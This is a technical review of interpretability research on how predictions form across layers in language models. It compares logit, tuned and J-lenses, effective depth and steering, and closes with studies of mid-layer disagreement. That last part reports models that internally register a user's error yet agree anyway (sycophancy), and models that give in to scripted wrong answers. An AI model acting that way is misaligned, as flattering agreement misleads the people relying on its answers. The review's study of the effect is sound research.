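Liu and colleagues trained networks without attention, but *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) attributes the inverse law to attention itself. On the harder of that paper's two tasks, all layers share part of the error, and averaging can't remove that part. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) derives a depth exponent that depends on the structure of the data. On that account, an exponent of 1 would be specific to the task, and other data could give a different value.

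Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, emphasize the growth of the residual stream. Each layer receives a normalized copy of the stream, so its contribution doesn't automatically grow with the stream. In a deep model, late layers may therefore barely change the stream. The researchers trained models that differed only in depth and counted a layer as effective if replacing it with the best linear map raised the loss by more than 10%.

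| Layers | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 13.47 |

As models grow, the number of effective layers rises but their share of all layers falls. The exact counts are doubtful because the paper also gives the 12-layer model a usefulness score of 0.75, which would make only nine of its layers effective.

Because these models all have the same width, they also allow a small check of the inverse law. An inverse curve through the first and last perplexities predicts 13.62 and 13.52 for the two in between. A decline with the logarithm of depth predicts 13.65 and 13.54, slightly closer to the measured values. Four models over this range aren't enough to determine the exponent.

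Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, report that too many layers can make a model worse. At a fixed width of 512, loss rose from 3.435 with 16 layers to 3.468 with 24. They attribute this rise to weak training signals in the earliest layers. But loss fell to 3.441 with 32 layers, and each result comes from a single run. They also used the same learning rate at every depth, whereas Muhtar and colleagues tuned it for each model and saw steady improvement, so the rise may reflect poor tuning at greater depth.

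How much late layers contribute also depends on a model's design and training. Muhtar and colleagues raised a 32-layer model's accuracy 4.6 points by combining methods that make its computation sparser. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* finds that models use their depth more effectively when developers gradually add layers to the middle during training.

### Protein language models

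Siji and colleagues repeated the layer-skipping test on 26 protein models from seven families. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on later computations, and this pattern was clearer in larger models. In ESM2, which predicts masked amino acids, the pattern was clear from 150 million parameters and strongest at 15 billion. Under the tuned lens, top-1 agreement in the larger ESM2 models rose most in the final layers, so late layers again changed the prediction while having little effect on other positions.

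In these models, a layer's agreement with the final layer did not track its usefulness for prediction. Siji and colleagues used each layer's readout to predict the effects of mutations. ESM2 models with at least 650 million parameters performed well by the middle layers and improved little after that, while smaller models kept improving.

ProGen3 and ESM3 differ from the other families. ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts model, shows the split between early and late layers, but the split doesn't sharpen as the model grows. ESM3 takes both protein sequence and structure as input, and its early layers have the weakest effects. Its readouts barely improve at predicting mutations over the first 60% of the network, perhaps because those layers mainly convert sequence and structure into a common format.

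## Do large models still need a correction for representational drift?

Most of the comparisons between model sizes used the logit lens, so agreement that seems to come late in a large model could partly reflect the format of its middle layers. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) work as if large models are readable enough without a correction. They used the logit lens on models of up to 32 billion parameters, after finding that a tuned lens gave nearly the same readings on models of 7 and 8 billion. By contrast, the 2023 paper *CRaSh* asserts that the logit lens fails more as models get deeper.

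In models of up to 32 billion parameters, a trained correction still makes a large difference when the readout has to match the final layer over the whole vocabulary, but very little when the readout only has to answer a yes-or-no question.

### What would decide between the two claims

The quantity to measure is the gain from the correction at relative depth x, for several sizes of one family:

gain(x) = agreement of the tuned lens at x − agreement of the logit lens at x

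At the same x, the gain from the correction should shrink with model size if larger models need it less, and grow if drift gets worse with size.

The logit lens alone can't show whether a larger model's representations have drifted further from the final layer's format or its prediction forms later. Suppose that three quarters of the way through a small model, top-1 agreement is 0.30 with the logit lens and 0.60 with the tuned lens, and that at the same relative depth in a larger model, logit-lens agreement falls to 0.20. If tuned-lens agreement stays at 0.60, a linear map can still recover as much as before, and the format has drifted further. If it falls to 0.50, the gain from the tuned lens is still 0.30, and the larger model's prediction probably just forms later.

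Lombardo and colleagues came closest to this test, with lenses trained on the same data for eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. But they averaged their results by phase of the network, and the phases begin and end at different relative depths in different models, so the averages don't give the gain at the same relative depth for each size.

### GPT-2 small, layer by layer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) ran both lenses after every layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. Each lens's score is the share of positions where its top token was the actual next token. The last column below is the gain divided by the gap between the logit lens's score and the final layer's 39.0%.

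| Layers completed | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Gain (points) | Share of shortfall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.8 | 7% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 | 17% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 5.8 | 17% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 6.7 | 19% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 6.6 | 19% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.7 | 20% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 7.6 | 25% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 | 29% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 7.6 | 35% |
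| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.9 | 42% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 | 57% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 | 63% |
| 12 (final) | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 | – |

The correction adds the most points in the middle layers, but the share of the shortfall it recovers keeps rising towards the final layer. After one layer, five sixths of the shortfall remains even with the correction, probably mostly because the model has yet to compute the missing information. After eleven layers, the correction recovers nearly two thirds of the shortfall, so that part came from a difference in format.

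From the seventh layer on, the correction lets the tuned lens reach a given score about one layer earlier than the logit lens. The tuned lens scores 29.7% after nine layers, and the logit lens reaches 29.5% after ten. Both curves rise slowly in the first half of the model and fastest between the seventh and tenth layers. In this model, the correction therefore shifts the curve by roughly a twelfth of the depth without changing which layers appear to contribute most.

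These figures measure accuracy, which only sets an upper limit on agreement:

top-1 agreement ≤ 1 − |accuracy of the final layer − accuracy of the earlier layer|

After eleven layers, agreement is at most 95.4% for the logit lens and 98.3% for the tuned lens, and it could be far lower. Another of Balogh's counts shows how accuracy and agreement can differ. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at one or more depths for 47% of positions, but the final layer was right at only 39%. At the other 8%, an earlier layer had the correct token and the final layer did not. Those earlier readings count as successes when measuring accuracy but would count as failures when measuring agreement.

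### Yes-or-no readings in larger models

Li and colleagues studied when a model commits to an answer during its written reasoning. At each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer token, and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 0.3. To check these readings, they trained a tuned lens on 30 problems and compared whether the two lenses classified the model as committed.

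| Model and benchmark | Verdicts on which the lenses agree |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, planning puzzles | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition mathematics | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, competition mathematics | 99.4% |

They conclude that the logit lens does not systematically bias their measurements. That may well be right for this particular verdict, but the figures are weak evidence about drift, partly because a threshold discards most of the information. Probabilities of 0.31 and 0.99 both count as "yes", while 0.0001 and 0.29 count as "no".

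Two readouts can also agree often by chance when one verdict is rare. If two unrelated readouts each gave "no" 99% of the time, they would agree on 98% of readings. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability came in the final 13% of layers on most tests. So if the comparison included earlier layers, either lens would usually have given "no" there.

The training set was also very small, at 30 problems. Each layer's translator for Qwen2.5-7B has about 12.8 million parameters, and Belrose and colleagues trained their translators on 66 million tokens. If training started from the identity, as theirs did, 30 problems may hardly have moved the tuned lens away from the logit lens.

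A second check, using Patchscopes, gave a much lower figure. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model put it into words. It matched the logit lens on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer. In almost every mismatch, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't. These extra answers more likely come from the extra computation that Patchscopes performs than from correcting drift, since the mismatch was just as large at the final layer, where the logit lens reproduces the model's own output and there is no drift to correct.

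Li and colleagues tested whether the direction that the logit lens reads still matters in models with 32 billion parameters. They removed the answer token's unembedding direction from the residual stream and let the model continue. Averaged over layers and benchmarks, 12.8% and 16.1% of answers switched between right and wrong in two 7B models, compared with 11.7% and 16.7% in two 32B models. The direction seems to matter about as much in the larger models. However, each test at 32B used only 20 problems, and the strongest removals sometimes reduced the output to repeated fragments of the answer word, so some of the switches reflect damage to the model's writing. Li and colleagues didn't try the tuned lens at 32B, and their experiment can't show whether the answer was present in directions that the logit lens misses.

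### True or false in BoolQ

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used a finer measure on a similarly narrow question. BoolQ gives a model a passage and a question, and the model has to answer "true" or "false". They followed the log-odds between the two words through the layers of five open models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. If z is the normalized vector and u(true) and u(false) are the two words' rows in the unembedding, then

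log-odds = log p(true) − log p(false) = z · (u(true) − u(false))

The log-odds depend on a single direction in the residual stream, which has 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B. Drift at right angles to that direction leaves the log-odds unchanged but may completely change the rest of the distribution.

Suppose the final layer gives "true" a probability of 0.80, "false" 0.15 and some unrelated token 0.05. A middle layer gives them 0.008, 0.0015 and 0.9905. The odds of "true" against "false" are 5.3 to 1 in both, so the binary answer agrees perfectly. But the top tokens differ, and

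KL = 0.80 ln(100) + 0.15 ln(100) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.9905) ≈ 4.2 nats

A readout of this kind would be fine for studying how the model chooses between the two answers, and useless for early exit.

In all five models, the log-odds separated true from false questions almost entirely in the second half of the network. Chlenski and colleagues also deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. The resulting change in the vector reached about its full size within the first tenth of the layers, but the log-odds barely changed until much later. The effect on the log-odds then grew by a factor of 10 to 100 over the last 30% of the layers. The early vectors therefore reflected the deletion, which leaves open whether they already held its effect on the answer in another format.

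To test this, Chlenski and colleagues trained tuned lenses on separate BoolQ questions and repeated the analysis on 100 held-out prompts. The results changed little, which suggests that the answer appears late on this task because the model computes it late. This null result is more informative than the 99.2% because it concerns a continuous quantity. The lens training should also have rewarded getting the choice right, since a model instructed to answer only "true" or "false" puts most of its final probability on those two words. The analysis used one random seed and only some of the layers, and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

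The same models give quite different results over the whole vocabulary. With the logit lens, the median KL divergence from the final distribution fell below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers of each model, no earlier than layer 22 of 24 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and layer 46 of 48 in the largest. The threshold is strict, and the reported results don't include how far a tuned lens would lower the KL, so they can't distinguish drift from late computation. They do rule out the simplest version of the claim that large models need no correction, which is that the logit lens alone comes close to the final distribution well before the last layer.

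### Does model size or the task explain the difference?

| Study | Model size | What the readout has to get right | Effect of a trained correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balogh | 124M | the next token | up to 8 points more accurate |
| Belrose and colleagues | up to 20B | the next token's probability | lower perplexity throughout |
| Li and colleagues | 7B–8B | whether one token's probability exceeds 0.3 | under 1% of verdicts change |
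| Chlenski and colleagues | 0.5B–14B | "true" against "false" | little change |
| Lombardo and colleagues | 1B–32B | the final layer's top token | middle-phase agreement rises from 0.03–0.10 to as much as 0.56 |

The last row includes larger models and shows the biggest gain, so models don't outgrow the correction somewhere between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, as the first and third rows alone might suggest. Li and colleagues found almost no effect in the Qwen2.5 family, while Lombardo and colleagues found a very large one in the same family. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from what the readout has to get right.

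It is harder to say whether the need for a correction grows with model size. In Lombardo and colleagues' models, the last phase, where the logit lens becomes readable, began about the same number of layers before the output whatever the model's depth. The unreadable part therefore makes up a larger share of a deeper network, and in that limited sense *CRaSh* is right. But this doesn't show whether the gain from a correction at a given relative depth is larger in larger models.

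Makou and colleagues' copying task provides only a small check within one model family, Pythia. The correction changed the extra delay for rare words by at most about a quarter, but the largest model tested had just 1.4 billion parameters.

### Choosing a layer to steer

A correction can also make a readout worse for its purpose. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that, on Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens was a better guide than the corrected lens to the layer where adding a vector changes the output most. An exhaustive search over the 26 layers gave the best possible effect, and the table shows how much of that effect steering achieves at the layer where each lens is most accurate.

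| Kind of fact | Logit lens | Logit lens, last layer excluded | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% | −2% |
| Sequences | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Opposites, plurals and tenses | 99.7% | 99.6% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

The tuned lens tends to decode an answer a few layers before the model's own unembedding can. For analogies and sequences, it identified layer 21, but the best layer for steering was 24. A steering vector added at layer 21 is still in the wrong format to have its full effect on the output.

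Its one success may be due to a measurement fault. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own calculation, so its accuracy has to equal the model's. On geography, however, the lens scored 28% at Gemma's last layer, while the model got 60.1% right. A similar drop occurred in a Qwen model, where the logit lens scored 0.2% on geography at the last layer and the tuned lens scored 57.6%. The paper attributes the drop in Qwen to a normalization mismatch, and suggests that Gemma's last layer has a different structure because the tuned lens didn't repair it. But drift can't exist at the layer whose format defines the target. Some software returns the last vector already normalized, and normalizing it a second time could cause such a drop. With the last layer excluded, the logit lens finds the right layer for geography too. (The tuned lens chose the last layer for arithmetic, so excluding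 it might help there as well.)

Gemma is the only model on which the paper compares the two lenses as guides to steering. For Pythia-2.8B, it compares only their readouts, and its main text and appendix contradict each other on whether the tuned lens removed a last-layer drop or made no difference. The steering results are noisy because some vectors came from very few examples of the chosen answer, with three prompts for analogies and four for opposites, plurals and tenses.

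The uncorrected logit lens predicted steering effects better in larger Pythia models. Across 23 pairs of opposed concepts, such as hot and cold, the correlation between the lens's highest accuracy at any layer and the largest steering effect rose from 0.42 at 160 million parameters to 0.86 at 2.8 billion, and stayed there at 6.9 billion. This supports using the uncorrected lens on larger models, at least for steering. Part of the rise may be because accuracy varied too little between pairs in the smaller models to show a strong correlation, since the lens exceeded 10% accuracy on only five of the 23 pairs in the smallest model.

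The same paper also shows that a correction can be too powerful. It reports results from a small neural network trained at each layer of Gemma to adjust the vector before decoding, with the correct answers as the target. On geography, the network at the best layer got 100% right, although Gemma itself got only 60.1%. The network must therefore have learned some of the answers, or how to work them out, during its own training. High accuracy at early layers, such as 91% on sequences at layer 5, is poor evidence that Gemma had reached its answer by then. A tuned lens is less prone to this problem because it is linear and learns to match the model's output, including the errors.

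### Image positions

The tuned lens also did worse than the logit lens on three of the four image models in *LatentLens*. GPT-5 judged whether each lens's words described the part of the image at a given position, and the table gives the share of positions that passed.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Comparison with text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |
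| Qwen2-7B, SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |

The last column shows the paper's own method, which skips the unembedding. It stores vectors from eight layers of the same language model, spread from near the input to near the output, as the model reads millions of ordinary captions. It then finds the stored vectors most similar to the one at the image position. Its success shows that most vectors at image positions resemble the model's representations of relevant words. Both lenses missed this because they extract a next-token prediction, and matching that prediction more closely doesn't reveal the image's content.

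Undertraining may have contributed, since the lenses were trained on about 1.15 million image positions, less than a fiftieth of the data that Belrose and colleagues used. This might help explain why the OLMo model's lens lost most near the output, where there should be little left to correct.

*LatentLens* also reports an apparent effect of model size that disappeared after a simple correction. With the comparison method, about 86% of positions were interpretable in Molmo-7B, but only 33% to 35% in two models with 32 and 34 billion parameters. In November 2026, the researchers traced sharp drops in those two models and a 7B model to a handful of stored vectors that were the nearest match for most positions, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension by its own mean and spread fixed this, and interpretability then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across the layers. The information was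 present in the larger models, which had looked less readable mainly because of how the method measured similarity.

### The J-lens on four open models

The J-lens, which corrects by average causal effect, needs a separate comparison because it isn't meant to reproduce the final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens agreed with the final layer less than the logit lens did through most of the network. If the J-lens finds unspoken concepts better than the logit lens, the uncorrected readout misses content, but this doesn't show that a correction would make the layers agree earlier.

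*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested both lenses on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. The model first answered alone. Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again. When it switched to their answer, Ni and Zou checked whether the vector at the start of its answer still held "Spain". Their score is the share of readings with the correct intermediate step among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated step, averaged over layers fixed in advance.

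| Model | Layers used | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17–23 of 32 | 0.03 | below 0.03 |

By this score, the J-lens beats the logit lens in all four models, though only negligibly in Llama. This result depends on the 100-token cutoff. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cutoff, the logit lens did about as well as the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better in Gemma. The J-lens apparently kept its lead only in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama. In the other two models, the logit lens registered the intermediate step but ranked it too low to appear near the top of the list.

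The choice of layers also matters, especially for the largest model. The original rule selected layers where the J-lens read the intermediate step well. On Qwen3.6-27B, this left only layer 62, where both lenses did equally well. Ni and Zou then wrote a new rule that required the J-lens to beat the logit lens by at least 0.25 on a separate set of questions. The J-lens's lead at layers 52 to 55 is therefore partly a result of this rule, but the test also showed that the lead held on new questions and after the model had given in.

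Gemma provides a fairer comparison because the rule for choosing its layers didn't use the logit lens. The two lenses scored 0.61 and 0.54 when the model kept its original answer under pressure, and 0.24 and 0.05 when it gave in. A fixed change of format between layers would affect both situations alike, so drift alone doesn't explain why the gap widened. Tokens related to the wrong answer may have filled the top of the logit lens's list and pushed the intermediate step below rank 100.

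The J-lens has an advantage on ranks in the 4B Qwen model but not in the 27B one. This may not mean that larger models need the correction less, because the two models belong to different generations, their layers were chosen by different rules, and the advantage is also missing in the much smaller Gemma. In addition, only 8% of the 4B model's answers changed to the wrong one, so its score of 0.85 rests on about 53 cases, compared with about 186 for the 27B model.

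Results from other replications also vary by model. On Qwen3.5-4B, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the J-lens did better than the logit lens in most settings, which fits the result above. The attempted replication on GPT-2 failed. Few models have been tested, and no family has been tested at several sizes with the same layers and measure, so the evidence doesn't yet support a rule about how the J-lens's advantage changes with scale.

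### When to fit a correction

A researcher who wants to know how closely a layer's prediction matches the final one over the whole vocabulary should fit a tuned lens, unless the layer is among the last few. This applies to large models as much as to small ones, and especially to comparisons between models, because a difference under the logit lens could come from drift alone. A quick check is to train a lens at one layer, about three quarters of the way through each model, and compare top-1 agreement with and without it on held-out text. If the gain in agreement differs between the models by about as much as the effect being studied, every layer needs a lens. The compute needed is seldom a good reason to skip this, since Belrose and colleagues trained full sets of lenses in under an hour on one machine.

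For a choice between two fixed answers, the logit lens is a reasonable start, and a tuned lens can check its results on a sample of prompts. The check should compare the two lenses' log-odds, because their yes-or-no verdicts can agree by chance.

The uncorrected readout is the right one when the model's own unembedding will produce the output, as in steering or in early exit without an added map. The J-lens is worth trying for concepts that the model never outputs, but it needs to be compared with the logit lens on each new model, by rank as well as by its top tokens. At image positions, a lens trained on next-token predictions has the wrong target, and comparing the vectors with those from ordinary text works much better.

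## When middle layers favour a different answer, does model size change the disagreement?

A middle layer can disagree with the final layer even when the lens reads it correctly, because later layers sometimes replace one answer with another. A better lens shouldn't remove this kind of disagreement. It differs from the unspoken steps that the J-lens finds, such as "Mars" on the way to "red", because here both answers are candidates for the same position in the output. On such prompts, the saturation layer can't come before the replacement, so agreement comes late even if the middle layers are easy to read.

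Researchers have mostly looked for these disagreements in prompts that push a model towards a wrong answer. The best comparison within one family, Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, shows no clear effect of size. In a newer series of three models, the disagreement seems to vanish at 70 billion parameters, but each model comes from a different family.

### False examples and the heads that copy them

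The idea goes back to *Overthinking the Truth*, in which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task and then a new item to classify. The examples had correct labels in one version and consistently swapped labels in the other, so that every positive film review was labelled "negative". They applied the logit lens to 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 datasets.

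In tasks with two labels, an answer counted as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median across the dataset. This cancels any fixed preference for one label, which would otherwise dominate the early layers' readouts. However, a layer can score well this way without often ranking the right label first.

Accuracy was similar with right and wrong labels in the early layers, then diverged. In the 28-layer GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with right labels and fall with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues call this decline "overthinking" because stopping early would have given better answers. The table shows average accuracy with wrong labels, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

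| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention | Without late feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

Only GPT-J, the middle model in size, gains clearly more than the noise when its late layers are removed. Even in GPT-J, wrong labels do much of their harm before those layers. With right labels, it scores 64.0% at layer 16 and 65.5% at the final layer. The gap between its scores with right and wrong labels is already 16 points at layer 16 and grows to 28 by the final layer.

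In GPT-J, removing late attention helps as much as removing whole layers, while removing late feedforward networks does very little. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to "false induction heads", attention heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J narrowed the gap by an average of 39% and lowered accuracy with right labels by about one point. Removing five random heads made little difference. Because removing the heads changes the model's actual output, the result is good evidence that late attention brings in the wrong labels.

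The middle layers seem to do better because the label words have meanings of their own. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset and kept the labels wrong, early exit no longer beat chance. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for a similar change in character counting. It reads each layer before attention and before the feedforward network to find where a model suppresses the right count.

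Halawi and colleagues conclude that model size doesn't seem to affect overthinking. The results for the four Pythia models support this, at least as measured by the number of datasets on which an early exit beats the full model when the labels are wrong.

| Pythia model | Layers | Exit after layer | Share of depth | Datasets where the exit does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 24 | 14 | 0.58 | 11 of 16 |
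| 2.8B | 32 | 13 | 0.41 | 11 of 16 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 5 | 0.16 | 11 of 16 |
| 12B | 36 | 16 | 0.44 | 11 of 16 |

The number of datasets that improve with early exit stays the same over a thirtyfold range of model size, and the exit layer doesn't rise or fall steadily with size. But these counts don't measure how large each improvement is. If early exit made no difference, 11 or more of 16 datasets would still improve by chance about one time in ten, and more often if the exit layer was picked after looking at the curves. A modest effect of model size could easily go undetected.

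### Eight examples with the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used a more extreme prompt, in which all eight examples had the same label. A typical prompt gives eight examples labelled "cat" and then describes a dog. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels.

In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on about 100% of these items at layers 9 to 11, despite the eight "cat" labels, but on 0% by layer 14. In Pythia-1B, which also has 16 layers, the change happened gradually from layer 7 to layer 11. Liu concludes that both models compute the correct answer and then override it.

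The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because Liu scored only the dog items. A readout that always preferred "dog" would also score 100% on these items, and 0% on cat items. The balanced prompts give some reason to suspect this, since the readout also scores about 100% on them at layers 9 to 11, although the model ends up at only 49%. Liu correctly points out that both kinds of prompt use the same lens, so a bias in the lens can't explain the difference between them. But this doesn't show that the middle layers had identified the dog. Scoring cat items at the same layers would be a simple check.

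Liu also used activation patching, which copies part of a model's computation from one run into another. For each test item, Liu recorded what attention added at the last position when the labels were balanced, and put those vectors into the run with eight "cat" labels. If P is the probability of "dog", then

recovery = (P patched − P misleading) / (P balanced − P misleading)

Patching layers 7, 10 and 11 of Pythia-1B raised the probability from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 measured with the balanced prompt. Liu reports a recovery of 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 112%. Only one of the other 559 possible sets of three layers recovered more, and the average set recovered 18%. Feedforward networks contributed little. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five layers recovered 89%.

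So attention in a few layers is enough to carry the effect of the labels to the output, and in that sense the override is causal. The evidence that the model had the right answer first is weaker. The patched vectors come from a run in which some examples had the label "dog", so they may supply that answer rather than reveal that the model already had it. Three of the five Llama layers (7, 9, 10, 14 and 15) also come before layer 11, so the labels already influence the outcome while the lens output is still "dog".

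The models must be doing more than copying a single wrong label. When Liu drew the labels from five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The models seem to treat the labels in the examples as the list of permitted answers.

Liu finds the largest effect in the largest model, Qwen3-8B, where accuracy was 86 points lower with misleading labels than with balanced ones. But accuracy with misleading labels is close to zero in almost every case, so the gap mostly reflects each model's accuracy with balanced labels. The gap grew from 53 to 69 points between two sizes of Qwen3.5 and shrank from 51 to 48 between two sizes of Llama 3.2. Liu read the layers of only the two 1-billion-parameter models, so the results don't show whether the point of override changes with model size.

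### Agreeing with a mistaken user, from 2B to 70B

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested it with trivia questions, in which the user proposes an answer and asks "Am I correct?". Using the logit lens, Pandey followed the log-odds between the model's answer token and its opposite in three instruction-tuned models. At each layer the measure is

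difference = average log-odds when the model resists − average log-odds when it agrees

| Model | Layers | Peak difference | Layer of the peak | Final difference | Peak above final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.12 | 19 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.60 | 30 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.86 | 80 (final) | 1.86 | 0% |

In the two smaller models, the difference peaks and then falls by about half. In the 70B model, it is highest at the final layer, with no peak in the middle. Pandey takes the peaks as a sign that the smaller models detect the error and then override it, and suggests that the override is spread over many layers in the 70B model.

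A peak in this difference can occur without an override. For example, the log-odds could average +10 in trials where the model resists and −10 in trials where it agrees, then shrink to +4.4 and −4.4. The difference would fall from 20 to about 9, much as in Gemma, but neither average would change sign. In an override, the trials where the model agrees would switch from favouring the correction to favouring the user, so those trials have to be examined separately. Mistral's peak also comes only two layers before the end, well past the middle of the network.

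Even if every peak did mark an override, three models from different families couldn't establish a trend with size. Three unrelated models would fall into this order by chance one time in six. They also differ in training data, architecture and post-training, any of which could change the curve. Post-training alone has a large effect on the behaviour. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with mistaken users in 39% of trials, while Llama-3.3-70B, built on the same base weights, did so in 3.5%. The family matters too. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that Gemma-3-12B represents sycophancy about facts and about opinions in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B, a model of fairly similar size.

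A result from a smaller Llama model makes the family explanation more plausible. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions, with and without a user's wrong opinion in the prompt. Under the logit lens, the first ten layers favoured neither the right answer nor the user's. The results for the two kinds of prompt then diverged, and by about layer 19 of 32 the user's answer dominated when the prompt contained an opinion. With an opinion present, the model did not strongly prefer the right answer at any layer. The opinion seems to have prevented that preference from forming rather than overriding it, so an early exit would not have recovered the right answer.

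So the missing peak in Llama-3.1-70B may have more to do with Llama than with its 70 billion parameters, though the two studies use different questions and measures. Wang and colleagues can't test the effect of size because they deliberately chose seven models of similar size. Patching Llama at layer 32 reduced sycophancy in their study, but that is the last layer, where replacing the vector amounts to replacing the prediction. The obvious next step would be to run the same lens test on Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma-2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, which Pandey's wider study includes.

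The 70B model does seem to detect the user's error. When Pandey removed the direction in the residual stream that separates wrong user claims from right ones, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with mistaken users 10.5 percentage points more often. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing 13 attention heads raised the rate of agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). These interventions, which don't involve the lens, show that a model can use a signal about the error whether or not its lens curve has a peak.

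### When steering works but the lens finds nothing

A model may also be able to produce an answer that the lens can't find at any layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which can make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Nadaf built each one by averaging the residual-stream vector over prompts with worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, and subtracting the average over prompts without examples. Adding the result at one layer steers the model towards the task.

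Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering counted as working if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Decoding counted as working if the logit lens, applied without steering at the best layer, ranked the answer's first token in its top ten in more than 10% of cases.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

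The ten cases where only steering worked include capitals in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a vector at layer 4 led to the right capital up to 88% of the time, but the lens score didn't exceed 5.6% at any layer.

Nadaf tried to rule out a difference in format with a tuned lens, which left 13 of 14 such gaps open (this check counted 14 cases, not ten). But this lens could only rescale and shift each dimension separately, so it couldn't undo the swap in the earlier two-entry example, and a rotated format remains possible. A small neural network trained on each layer's vectors did better, recovering the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf compared it with an identical network trained on shuffled answers to check that it hadn't just learned which answers were common.

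Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. The lens score counted only the answer's first token, predicted as the very next token, whereas steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens. The lens score includes the last layer, so the 5.6% means that even the model's own unsteered output rarely had the expected token in its top ten. After steering, the lens score for capitals in this model still never exceeded 7.8%. If that figure also includes the last layer, either the steered model must usually write something else before the capital, or the scoring used the wrong form of the token.

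The ten cases are therefore weaker evidence of hidden answers than they first appear, but they are still a good reason not to conclude that an answer is absent just because a readout fails to find it. In Llama-3.1-70B, low values in the middle layers could mean that no preference has formed yet, or that it has formed in a direction the unembedding doesn't read. One could test this by copying middle-layer vectors from trials where the model resists into trials where it agrees, and checking whether its answer changes. Nadaf suggests that larger models may keep their middle layers closer to the unembedding's format, but the study can't test this because it includes no model above 9 billion parameters.
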